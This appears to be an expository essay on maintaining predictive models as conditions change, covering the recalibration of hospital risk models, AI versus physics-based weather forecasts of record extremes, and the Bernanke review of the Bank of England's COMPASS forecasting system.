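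In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, a logistic regression and a boosted-tree model both overestimated risk so much that patients with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 9%. Adjusting only two numbers, the intercept and slope, made the logistic model's predictions match actual risk almost exactly and corrected most of the boosted model's error. The c-statistics stayed at 0.80 and 0.82 because the adjustment doesn't change how each model ranks patients by risk.

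**Refitting the coefficients.** Sometimes the model ranks patients in the wrong order. Suppose doctors used to prescribe a drug only to very sick patients and now give it to nearly everyone. The drug no longer signals high risk, but changing a or b can't lower its weight without changing all the others. The hospital then has to re-estimate every weight, which requires enough recent cases to separate each input's effect. For a machine-learning model this means retraining, and Vela and colleagues warn that the result can depend on arbitrary details such as the random numbers used to start training.

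A hospital may need to rebuild its model with different inputs or a different kind of equation if a new blood test replaces an old one, or if a new treatment changes who is at risk. It must wait until its records contain the new input for enough patients, and then test the finished model on patients whose records weren't used to build it.

### The cost of refitting too much

The larger repairs can correct more kinds of error, but each number they estimate adds parameter error. Suppose the halved odds are the only change and the hospital has outcomes for the same 1,020 patients, 60 of whom had kidney damage. The table gives the typical error in a patient's risk after each repair.

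| Repair | Numbers estimated | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.9 |
| Intercept | 1 | 1.0 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 1.5 |
| All coefficients | 20 | about 4.5 |

The last row assumes that each coefficient adds about as much error as the intercept. With only three cases per coefficient, the real error would probably be higher. Refitting is still better than doing nothing, but most of the benefit comes from changing the intercept, and estimating the other 19 coefficients undoes much of it. If nothing had changed at the hospital, the old model would have had no error, and refitting would have introduced an error of about 5 points.

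This error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. The veterans' hospitals have about 550,000 acute admissions a year, so the same refit there would add only about 0.2 points. *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System* describes how the VA recalibrates its model of hospital deaths every year to keep up with changes in diagnosis, record-keeping and treatment. A single small hospital that fully refitted its model every year could easily make it worse.

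In *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, Davis (2019) developed a statistical test that selects a simple repair unless a more complex one would perform better. Research on heart surgery gives this preference some support. Siregar and others, cited in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, compared several ways to update EuroSCORE and found that many improved it by similar amounts.

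Lending data show a similar pattern. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), recalibration removed 64% to 93% of the calibration error that logistic, boosted-tree and random-forest models showed in a later period. But the researchers recalibrated with outcomes from that same period, which a lender could not have known in time. A lender would have to use earlier outcomes, so its recalibration, like the money-demand corrections, would lag behind a continuing shift.

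The lag is shorter if the hospital notices the drift early. Davis and colleagues advise updating a model when its performance drops quickly, rather than only once or twice a year. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a system that updates a model's calibration curve as outcomes arrive, raises an alarm when the error passes a set limit, and selects a recent stable stretch of data for recalibration.

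### When recalibration hides the problem

Predicted and actual rates can differ because the outcome was defined differently, even if the model's numbers are still current. *Against reflexive recalibration* describes a model for heart disease, diabetes and related conditions that overestimated how common they were in an Australian study. The study defined cardiovascular disease differently from the data behind the model. A new intercept would have made the totals agree, but the definitions would still have differed.

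Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts, as Van Calster and colleagues point out. Suppose a patient has a 20% risk of kidney injury, an alert goes off when the predicted risk reaches 15%, and the doctors stop a drug that harms the kidneys, which cuts the risk to 10%. In the hospital's records, 10% of such patients now have injuries, so the model appears to overestimate their risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model to predict 10%, the alert stops, the doctors leave the drug in place, and the risk goes back to 20%. To avoid this, the hospital has to record what the doctors did after each alert and estimate the risk without that treatment.

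## Weather models in record-breaking conditions

A record-breaking heatwave is a harder test for a fitted model than a change in hospital treatments. Most patients after the change still resemble earlier ones, but the data behind a fitted weather model contain no heatwave as hot. Forecasters can run this test on two kinds of model, one built from the equations of physics and the other learned from decades of past weather. Both are extremely complex, so comparing them tests which kind of detail still works in new conditions.

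### Physical equations and learned patterns

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them over the next few minutes. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the day of the forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading model of this kind, HRES. The grid points in HRES are about 9 km apart on each of 137 levels, which makes more than 800 million boxes.

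The equations of motion come from physics, so nobody has to fit them to past weather. But raindrops and many clouds are smaller than a grid box, so modellers represent them with simplified formulas that contain adjustable numbers. *Using NWP to assess climate models* (Rodwell and Palmer, 2007) lists some of these numbers, with the values experts considered plausible for one climate model. (NWP, or numerical weather prediction, is forecasting with a physical model.) The highest plausible rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain was eight times the lowest, and the humidity at which clouds form ranged from 60% to 90%.

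A learned model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. Engineers fit all of the network's internal numbers to past weather, usually from 1979 onwards, using ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather that ECMWF made by combining old observations with an earlier version of its physical model. A learned model therefore picks up some physics indirectly, but usually nothing in it forces a forecast to obey the laws of motion.

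Learned models now usually forecast ordinary weather more accurately than numerical models, and they need far less computing. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that GraphCast, a learned model, beat HRES, a numerical model, on 90% of 1,380 measures.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested whether this lead extends to weather outside the range of the training data. It compared HRES with three learned models: Google DeepMind's GraphCast, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Fudan University's FuXi.

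A value in the test year counted as a record if it was hotter, colder or windier than anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same small square of land and calendar month. An unusually warm January day could therefore be a heat record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. A single heatwave can account for thousands of heat records, because each square and each time of day counts separately.

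| | All cases in 2020 | Records only |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES at most forecast lengths, Pangu-Weather didn't | HRES beat all three, for heat and for cold |
| Wind speed | All three beat HRES at nearly all forecast lengths | HRES beat all three |

HRES's advantage on records was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and smaller beyond five days. The pattern was the same in 2018.

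The learned models forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold ones. They also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather went past the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors were more evenly split between too high and too low.

### Why a good forecast can miss every record

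A forecast can show the same pattern of errors without a cap. Engineers usually train a model like GraphCast to minimize its average error. If they use squared error, the best single forecast is the average of everything that might happen.

Suppose the possible temperatures in two days have an average of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 38°C. About 16% of such days will break the record, with an average temperature of 41°C, so the forecast will be on average 3 degrees too low on those days. On days that beat the record by at least 2 degrees, it will be on average about 4.7 degrees too low. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make this argument and conclude that errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken are not evidence that a model can't extrapolate.

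Judging forecasts only on days that turned out extreme rewards a forecaster who predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

But the argument about averages doesn't explain HRES's lead, so HRES must have had some other advantage. If HRES had picked one of the possible outcomes at random, its forecasts for the days that later broke the record would still have averaged 38°C, and their typical error would have been larger than GraphCast's.

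One possibility is the data used for scoring. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring each learned model against ERA5, its training data. They scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts its forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, using the same reference for every model, and found that the temperature ranking depended on the reference. All three learned models had smaller errors than HRES on ERA5's heat and cold records when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when scored against the operational analysis. For the strength of record winds, HRES was more accurate with either reference.

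Many records in one of the two reference datasets are not records in the other. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 were in both.

### Forecasting a range of outcomes

Forecasters can avoid the problem with averages by using an ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible weather. Wessel and colleagues compared how well ECMWF's physical ensemble, a corrected version of it, and two learned ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, forecast heat over land in 2022. The correction adjusts the physical ensemble's average forecast for each place with an intercept, a slope and a seasonal term, much as a hospital recalibrates a risk model.

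| | Physical | Physical, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat records above every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Actual records for each one predicted, three days ahead | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Improvement in the accuracy of record probabilities, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |

The second row shows that the corrected ensemble caught more records partly by predicting too many. Without that row, the simple correction would look as good as the learned models.

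These scores use the operational analysis, which engineers had also used to fine-tune both learned models. Readings from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent check. The learned ensembles missed 50–52% of the heat records in those readings, compared with 62–63% for the physical ensemble. Their lead was smaller than against the operational analysis, and the study covers only one year and one kind of extreme, but it is good evidence against the idea that learned models can't forecast local heat records.

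Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on weather further beyond the old records. In forecasts two days ahead, their scores were 18% to 34% better than the physical ensemble's at the old heat record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations of the yearly extremes above it. However, only 28 cases in the data were that hot, and much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physical ensemble's. For wind, three of the learned ensembles did better than the physical one at the old record, but two of those lost that advantage on the most extreme winds in longer-range forecasts.

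Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to separate how much information a forecast contains about extremes from how well its numbers are scaled. They recalibrated each single forecast in the same way before scoring it. On this measure, GraphCast and FuXi forecasts contained more information about extremes than HRES forecasts in most settings, even at the thresholds for records. But the recalibration used the same outcomes as the scoring, so a forecaster, who has to recalibrate before the outcomes are known, might not get all of that improvement.

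Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and concluded that physical models still forecast record-breaking events better than learned models do. They counted only peer-reviewed studies, so their main comparison leaves out these newer ensemble results. They also found that learned models mostly do better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical storms, while the evidence on the strength of extreme events favours physical models.

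### Removing the strongest storms

A local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole world, because a temperature that London has never reached may be common in Madrid. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test by controlling what the training data contained. They used FourCastNet, a learned model, and data from 1979 to 2015.

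Tropical storms are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers removed every sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm, which cut about a quarter of the data. To check whether having less data was itself a problem, they made another dataset of the same size by randomly removing samples with weaker weather and keeping all the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each dataset, then tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

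The models trained on all the data, or on the randomly reduced data, predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The typical forecast from models trained without strong storms barely went below 980 hPa. Even when started from a storm that was already strong, these models predicted that it would weaken.

All these models were similarly accurate on ordinary global weather, weaker tropical storms and the paths of strong ones. A forecaster who checked only those scores would have missed the fault.

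The reduced training data still contained storms outside the tropics with pressure below 988 hPa, but these didn't help, probably because they get their energy differently and have a different wind pattern. When the researchers removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific, the models did much better on storms in that region. For three of the 13 western Pacific storms, the model with no strong examples from that region did about as well as the one trained on all the data. It seems to have learned from similar storms in other oceans.

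The same thing may have happened with Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, which GraphCast predicted well. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* treats that event as a case where weather new to one region resembles past weather in another. Predicting a local record is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than predicting a storm stronger than any in the training data.

FourCastNet is older than the best current models, and the experiment covers only one kind of weather. Newer ensembles have improved mainly at predicting where storms go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted location better than ECMWF's physical ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but the strongest winds it predicted were still too weak.

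Better training data may fix much of that. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, whose developers added a dedicated database of tropical storms to its ordinary training data. The model predicted storm strength better than specialised physical models, even though its input grid was far coarser. The database supplied information about strong storms that the ordinary data lacked, so this result is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment.

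### Why a detailed physical model can be less fragile

A weather model with 800 million boxes uses the same few equations in every box, so the boxes don't add 800 million separate assumptions. The counting argument, which treats every extra component as another one that can fail, therefore overstates how fragile the model is. The equations also hold in a storm of any strength. In terms of the half-overlap condition, their overlap is close to 1 even in conditions nobody has observed, and leaving them out would make the forecast worse.

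Above the lowest layer of air, the winds around a tropical storm stay roughly in balance with the difference in pressure between its centre and its edge. A physical model gets this balance from its equations. Sun and colleagues found it in the ERA5 data, but FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 km of the centre, even in the version trained on strong storms. A network can therefore forecast a familiar storm fairly well without having learned a rule that would apply to a stronger one.

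The simplified formulas for clouds and rain are less reliable. Messori and colleagues note that they may work well in most conditions but less well in extreme ones. A physical model also can't represent details smaller than its grid allows, and its forecasts have systematic errors, which is why the simple correction improved the ensemble's heat forecasts so much.

### Correcting the model every six hours

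Weather models also do well because forecasters keep correcting their starting point, which stops small errors from growing through weeks of repeated prediction. Rodwell and Palmer describe how ECMWF did this every six hours. Its forecasters used the model's latest short forecast as a first guess at the current weather, then combined it with new observations from around the world. This gave them a better estimate, called the analysis, from which they started the next forecast.

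Suppose a model wrongly cools the air over one region by 0.5°C every six hours. Without correction, it would be 2 degrees too cold after a day and 10 degrees too cold after five. Now suppose a correction every six hours halves the error. The first correction reduces it from 0.5 degrees to 0.25. Six hours later the error is 0.75, and the next correction reduces it to 0.375. After a few days, the error settles at 1 degree before each correction and 0.5 after.

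The model is as faulty as before, but its error no longer builds up. Google Flu Trends lacked this protection because it took in no official figures during the season.

This makes learned models dependent on physical ones, but it doesn't give physical models an advantage, because most learned models start from the same analyses. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that if physical modelling deteriorated, the training data and starting conditions of learned models would too. Researchers have begun to build models that forecast directly from observations, which would reduce this dependence.

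### Testing single processes in the first hours

In the example, each correction eventually adds 0.5°C, as much as the model wrongly removes. With a different weight on the observations, the remaining error would change, but the average correction would still cancel the drift. So a model that needs corrections in the same direction day after day has a systematic fault, and the size of the corrections shows how much error it adds each day.

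Rodwell and Palmer used this to test individual processes in a physical model. At every step, the model calculates the temperature change as a sum:

total change = air movement + radiation + convection + large-scale cloud and rain + other processes

Convection is the rise of warm, moist air in storm clouds. Over the Amazon in January, it heats the air strongly as water vapour condenses, while the rising motion cools the air by nearly as much. Averaged over a month, the heating and cooling should almost cancel, because the real atmosphere's temperature doesn't change much in that time. If they don't cancel in the first few hours of the forecasts, the model probably gets at least one process wrong. In those hours the model is still close to the observed weather, so errors from different processes have had little time to mix.

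They ran four forecasts a day for 31 days and averaged the changes over roughly the first six hours. They started the forecasts at four different times of day so that ordinary morning warming wouldn't be mistaken for a fault in the model. They also repeated the correction cycle separately for each version of the model, because a version started from another version's analysis might drift for that reason alone.

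Rodwell and Palmer altered the entrainment rate, which controls how much a rising storm cloud mixes with the air around it. An earlier project had run thousands of versions of a climate model, and some predicted up to about 12°C of warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. According to ECMWF's *The benefits of a seamless approach to prediction*, every version that predicted more than 6°C had its entrainment rate cut to a fifth. Rodwell and Palmer made the same cut in ECMWF's weather model. They also tried tripling the rate, and tested a new cloud scheme that ECMWF was considering.

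| Version | Imbalance in first hours (°C a day) | Tropical temperature error at day 5 (°C) | Amazon rain at day 5 (mm a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.378 | 1.19 | 5.8 |
| New cloud scheme | 0.376 | 1.19 | 6.6 |
| Entrainment cut to a fifth | 0.608 | 1.32 | 6.1 |
| Entrainment tripled | 0.454 | 1.48 | 8.6 |
| Observed | – | – | 7.1 |

Cutting entrainment to a fifth made the imbalance 61% larger than in the unaltered model. The separate terms showed that the increase came from storm clouds, which lost less moisture to the surrounding air and so heated the atmosphere more strongly and to a greater height.

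By day 5, the cause was much harder to find. Other processes had reacted to the stronger convection, bringing the altered model's rainfall over the Amazon slightly closer to the observed figure than the unaltered model's. The altered model's temperature forecasts were worse than the unaltered model's. The version with tripled entrainment had even worse temperature forecasts, although it had started closer to balance than the altered model.

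The faulty version also passed an ordinary climate test, which compares a model's long-run averages with the real climate. Its error was 39% larger than the unaltered model's, but smaller than the errors of some versions the earlier project had accepted. Rodwell and Palmer conclude that a model can get the present climate roughly right while representing the physics badly. Their model was different from the earlier project's, so their result doesn't rule out that project's high estimates of warming.

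The first-hours test took about 5% as much computing time as a 100-year climate simulation. The effects of different alterations were also roughly additive in the first hours, so researchers could estimate the effect of a combination without running it. Rodwell and Palmer calculated that 1,275 versions would cover about 15 billion combinations of settings.

The researchers had altered the model themselves, so they knew where the fault was. But a 1992 study that used only the first step of each forecast had found a real fault in how ECMWF's model represented the drag that certain atmospheric waves exert on the wind. Faults in temperature are harder to trace because several may be present at once. Two faults could also go unnoticed if they cancelled each other, though they would have to do so at nearly every place and height. The test also covers only processes that act within hours. A fault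 in how the deep ocean stores heat would hardly affect a six-hour forecast, so modellers need tests that run for longer to find it.

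## The upkeep of the Bank of England's forecasting model

Economists at the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, forecast up to three years ahead, so they may wait three years to learn that an equation was wrong, whereas a weather forecaster can check a six-hour forecast six hours later. In those three years, the economists have to produce twelve more forecasts. When they are short of time, they can adjust the next forecast by hand until it looks sensible and leave the equation unchanged.

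Such adjustments are part of a model's upkeep, the work of checking, refitting, patching and understanding it while it is in use. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes this upkeep in unusual detail. The Bank had asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after a series of large economic shocks. He and a small team held about 60 interviews and spent three weeks at the Bank while staff prepared a forecast.

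### COMPASS and its satellites

The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation close to 2%. A change in rates affects inflation more over the following year or two than in the first few months, so the committee needs a forecast.

The central model is COMPASS. *The Bank of England's forecasting platform* (Burgess, Fernandez-Corugedo and colleagues, 2013) introduced it with a suite of smaller models and two pieces of software for running them. COMPASS is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which means that its equations start from how households and firms make choices over time, allow for random shocks, and require those choices to be consistent with each other. It uses 18 economic data series. In the model, wages and prices adjust slowly and people are confident that inflation will be 2% in the long run, so its inflation forecasts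 always return to 2%, much as the old money-demand model kept returning to its fixed level.

COMPASS had no detailed account of banks or energy, and satellite models filled such gaps. One estimated how changes in interest rates and asset prices affected households, companies and banks. Another calculated further figures, such as unemployment, from COMPASS's output, using accounting rules and past relationships. Statistical models supplied the forecast for the first two quarters.

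The designers expected the central model, COMPASS, to have structural errors. In the slides *The Bank of England's forecasting platform*, Monti, one of the designers, lists coping with COMPASS's misspecification among the purposes of the suite, and describes the forecast as "ultimately determined by judgement, not models". According to a Bank of England (2013) summary, staff would re-estimate COMPASS regularly, and add or remove satellite models as economics advanced and policymakers' questions changed.

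### Judgement on top of judgement

Each forecast took about six weeks. Staff started from the previous quarter's forecast rather than a fresh run of the model, updated it with new data, and adjusted it where they thought the models were missing something. Committee members then made their own adjustments. For example, they came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages more, and for longer, than the models allowed, so they raised the forecasts for both inflation and wages.

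Staff recorded these judgements, but usually added each quarter's new ones to those from earlier quarters. Bernanke accepts that judgement is essential, because every model leaves things out. But if a forecast needs the same adjustment quarter after quarter, the model may be wrong, and the adjustment makes that harder to see. An outside reviewer had already warned the Bank in 2012 about relying on small changes to the previous forecast.

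### What the review found

Bernanke considered the software and models the Bank's most serious problem. COMPASS tended to predict too quick a return to normal, including to 2% inflation. Staff had stopped using it to predict the effects of changing interest rates, one of the main things a central bank wants from a model. Perhaps its most important remaining use was to combine the results of other models with human judgements and make sure the totals added up.

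Staff had not adequately maintained many of the other models either, despite the 2013 plans. They often had to copy results between models by hand. The Bank's database held several million series, but finding one or drawing a graph could require extra programs and several steps. Years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff had trouble running alternative scenarios, using past errors to improve the models, or trying different models.

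The quarterly forecast left staff little time to repair the system, and the unrepaired system made each forecast take longer. In a survey of 120 staff in teams that contribute to the forecast, only 45% of those with doctorates spent a substantial or moderate amount of time on it or on related analysis, compared with 73% of those without doctorates. Many staff with doctorates had the skills to repair the models but believed that their careers depended on publishing research. Staff had been in their current roles for about three years on average, so the people who had made a fix had often moved on.

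### Accuracy against other forecasters

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error, in percentage points) of forecasts made one year ahead. Bernanke compared the Bank with the average of outside forecasters.

| | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, Bank | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| Inflation, outside forecasters | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |
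| GDP growth, Bank | 0.85 | 12.95 | 3.75 |
| GDP growth, outside forecasters | 0.84 | 12.85 | 3.90 |
| Unemployment, Bank | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Unemployment, outside forecasters | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.66 |

The Bank's forecasts were about as accurate as those of outside forecasters. During the inflation surge, they were more accurate than those of the central banks of Sweden and the euro area, but less accurate than those of Canada, Norway and New Zealand. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2026) formally tested the Bank's inflation forecasts and also found them accurate relative to common benchmarks.

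These figures are poor evidence that bad upkeep made the Bank's forecasts worse. They don't rule it out, because the outside forecasters' models may have had similar faults. The Bank's inflation errors and theirs had a correlation of 0.97. The clearest harm from the neglected system was that it left staff no time for some analysis.

Better upkeep could not have prevented the largest error, in August 2021, when the Bank's inflation forecast for the last quarter of 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) reran that forecast with actual energy prices, which removed about half the error. Other global shocks explain most of the rest. The Bank then repeatedly predicted that inflation would fall sooner than it did, and a fault in the models is more likely to have contributed to those errors. Research by Bank staff suggests that its forecasts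 had underestimated how strongly higher wages feed into prices.

### Recommendations and repairs

Bernanke made twelve recommendations. On upkeep, he advised the Bank to modernise its data software, dedicate some staff to maintaining models, and replace or thoroughly rebuild COMPASS. He also wanted staff to trace large errors to their sources and regularly question old judgements. Other recommendations concerned communication, such as publishing alternative scenarios. He advised the Bank to repair the infrastructure first and accept that this would need extra resources, at least for a time.

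The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve recommendations on the day it published the review. It had begun moving to a new data system in early 2023. In her November 2024 speech *Managing the present, shaping the future*, Lombardelli described a major programme of investment in tools, processes and people, and said the Bank still had a long way to go.

The Bank rebuilt COMPASS rather than dropping it, and staff began using the new version in February 2025. *Decompositions, forecasts and scenarios from an estimated DSGE model* describes the additions, which include imported energy, long-run trends that can change, and more kinds of economic shock. As of January 2026, COMPASS was still the framework for forecasts beyond the first two quarters. Staff had also built software for evaluating forecast errors, and the Bank made the code public. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley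 and colleagues, 2026) documents the software.

*The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum* (Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek, 2026) reports that by June 2026 staff had added a model in which households differ in their wealth and housing. The Bank of England's annual report (2026) describes good progress, with more changes to come. The new models will need upkeep too, so the benefit depends on whether the Bank keeps staff free to maintain them after the programme ends.

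### Why a patch makes the next repair harder

A forecaster can often correct a fault with very little work. In 2015 an internal review found that the Bank's unemployment forecasts tended to be too high, and this continued. Forecasts for 2015–19 made three years ahead were too high by 1.0 percentage point on average, with a typical error of 1.1 points. Subtracting one point from each would have cut the typical error to about 0.5.

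For 2022–25, however, the average error at the same horizon was only 0.1, and the typical error was 0.5. Keeping the correction would have doubled the typical error to about 1.0. The later figures cover very few forecasts, but they illustrate the risk. A correction works only while the fault it offsets stays the same size, so someone has to keep checking that it has.

The problem spreads when other parts of the system use the patched result. Suppose inflation is 6% and will fall to 5% in a year. The central model has inflation returning to 2% too quickly, so it forecasts 4%. The committee agrees to add half a point, which makes the forecast 4.5%. Another team then builds a pay growth model that uses this forecast as an input. In the past, pay growth has been 1.5 points above the patched forecast, so the team adds 1.5 points and correctly predicts 6%.

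Later, someone repairs the central model so that it forecasts 5%.

| Stage | Inflation forecast (actual 5%) | Pay forecast (actual 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| After repairing the central model | 5.5% | 7.0% |
| After also removing the patch | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| After also refitting the pay model | 5.0% | 6.0% |

The central model is now right, but the inflation forecast is off by as much as before in the opposite direction, and the pay forecast, which was exactly right, is now a point too high. Someone who checked these results might well undo the repair. The repair helps only if three groups change their parts together, and each group has to know that the others' parts exist.

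Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), engineers at Google, described the same problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argue that machine-learning systems are quick to build but commonly have "massive ongoing maintenance costs". Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that save time now but create extra work later.

One source of debt is entanglement. When a model learns from many inputs, each weight depends on the others, so changing one input can change the best weight for every other. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Keeping separate models and averaging their results doesn't fully solve the problem. If one model's result is 2 points too high and another's is 2 points too low, their average is right, but fully correcting the first model makes the average 1 point too low.

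Another is the correction cascade. An engineer who needs a slightly different version of an existing model may train a second model to correct the first one's output, and a colleague may then train a third to correct the second. Each step is quicker than building a new model. But the later models have learned to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so improving an early model can make the final result worse. The engineers may end up unable to improve any one part without harming the whole. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling its owners, who then can't know what a change will break.

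Sculley and colleagues described these maintenance problems from experience and did not measure them. Bernanke's review is more recent evidence that the problems are real, and it concerns a system built largely on economic theory. It doesn't measure them either, or document a case at the Bank in which a repair broke a later model. But it describes many linked models, layers of old judgements and staff too busy to sort them out, which are the conditions in which such deadlocks arise.

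### How a backlog grows

A short interruption to maintenance can have lasting effects. Suppose a team has ten days left each quarter after producing its forecast. Two new faults appear every quarter and each takes five days to repair, so the team just keeps up. If it patches a fault instead of repairing it, every later forecast takes an extra day of manual work.

Suppose a crisis takes up all ten spare days in one quarter, so the team patches that quarter's two faults instead of repairing them. The patches need two days of manual work the next quarter, which leaves eight spare days, enough for 1.6 repairs, while two more faults appear. The backlog grows from 2 faults to 2.4, and then by a fifth every quarter. After nine quarters, the manual work takes up all ten spare days and repairs stop. Clearing the backlog then takes about fifty extra days of work, compared with ten at the start.

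A team that normally had fifteen spare days would have cleared the same backlog within three quarters. This supports Bernanke's advice to give maintenance its own staff, with extra resources until they catch up. Telling a fully occupied team to prioritise repairs would not give it the time to do them.

### What the detail gains

Maintenance is worth paying for if the detailed model forecasts sufficiently better than a crude one. The 2026 evaluation compared the Bank's forecasts for 2015–25 with two alternatives. One was an equation, refitted every quarter, that predicts each series from only its last one or two values. The other was the rebuilt COMPASS without satellite models or judgement. The table shows each alternative's typical error divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

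| | Current quarter | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, own past values | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, COMPASS alone | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GDP growth, own past values | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth, COMPASS alone | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, own past values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, COMPASS alone | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
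| Unemployment, own past values | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's large advantage in forecasting inflation and GDP growth was in the current quarter, when staff could use fresh data and their knowledge of events such as lockdowns. Two or three years ahead, the simple equation was about as accurate as the Bank's system of models, meetings and judgement. The equation forecast unemployment better than the Bank did up to a year ahead, partly because the government kept extending its pandemic job-support scheme after the Bank had assumed it would end.

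COMPASS alone was slightly more accurate than the Bank at forecasting inflation two and three years ahead. But economists designed this version after the energy crisis, when they knew that energy mattered, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. Domit, Monti and Sokol found in *A Bayesian VAR benchmark for COMPASS* that a purely statistical model outperformed the original COMPASS in at least some forecasts for 2000 to 2012.

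### A break-even calculation

The monetary value of accurate forecasts is hard to estimate for a central bank, but easier for a business. Suppose a bakery chain replaces the rule "the same as last Tuesday" with a detailed sales model. While the model works, it saves £10,000 a month in unsold bread and missed sales, or £120,000 a year. Upkeep costs £60,000 a year. About once every two years something changes, and until someone repairs the model, its forecasts cost the chain £20,000 a month more than the crude rule would.

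Each month of delay therefore costs £30,000, made up of the £20,000 loss and the £10,000 the model would have saved. With one shift every two years, that averages £15,000 a year for each month a repair takes:

yearly gain = £120,000 − £60,000 − £15,000 × months to repair

The chain covers its costs exactly if repairs take four months. If patches accumulate and upkeep rises to £90,000, it has to finish repairs in two months to break even.

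| Months to repair | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with upkeep of £60,000 | £60,000 | £30,000 | £0 | −£30,000 | −£120,000 |
| Gain with upkeep of £90,000 | £30,000 | £0 | −£30,000 | −£60,000 | −£150,000 |

Suppose the chain spends £60,000 a year on upkeep, and repairs take two months. It then cuts upkeep to £20,000 by letting its specialists go, and repairs take eight months. In a year without a shift, the cut looks like a saving of £40,000. Over many years, though, it turns an average gain of £30,000 a year into an average loss of £20,000. Managers who judge the cut by a few years without a shift will think it was a good decision.

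The chain could also keep the crude rule running and switch to it as soon as the detailed model starts doing worse. It would then lose only the £10,000 a month that the model would have saved. With upkeep at £60,000, the chain can take up to twelve months to repair the model and still break even, provided it notices the fault at once.

### The hidden costs of a crude model

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of adjusting the crude rule when it obviously won't work. Last Tuesday's sales are a bad guide to the Tuesday before Christmas, so each shop manager changes the figure by hand. If that takes £30,000 of managers' time a year, the detailed model can be broken for six months after each shift, rather than four, before it costs more than it gains.

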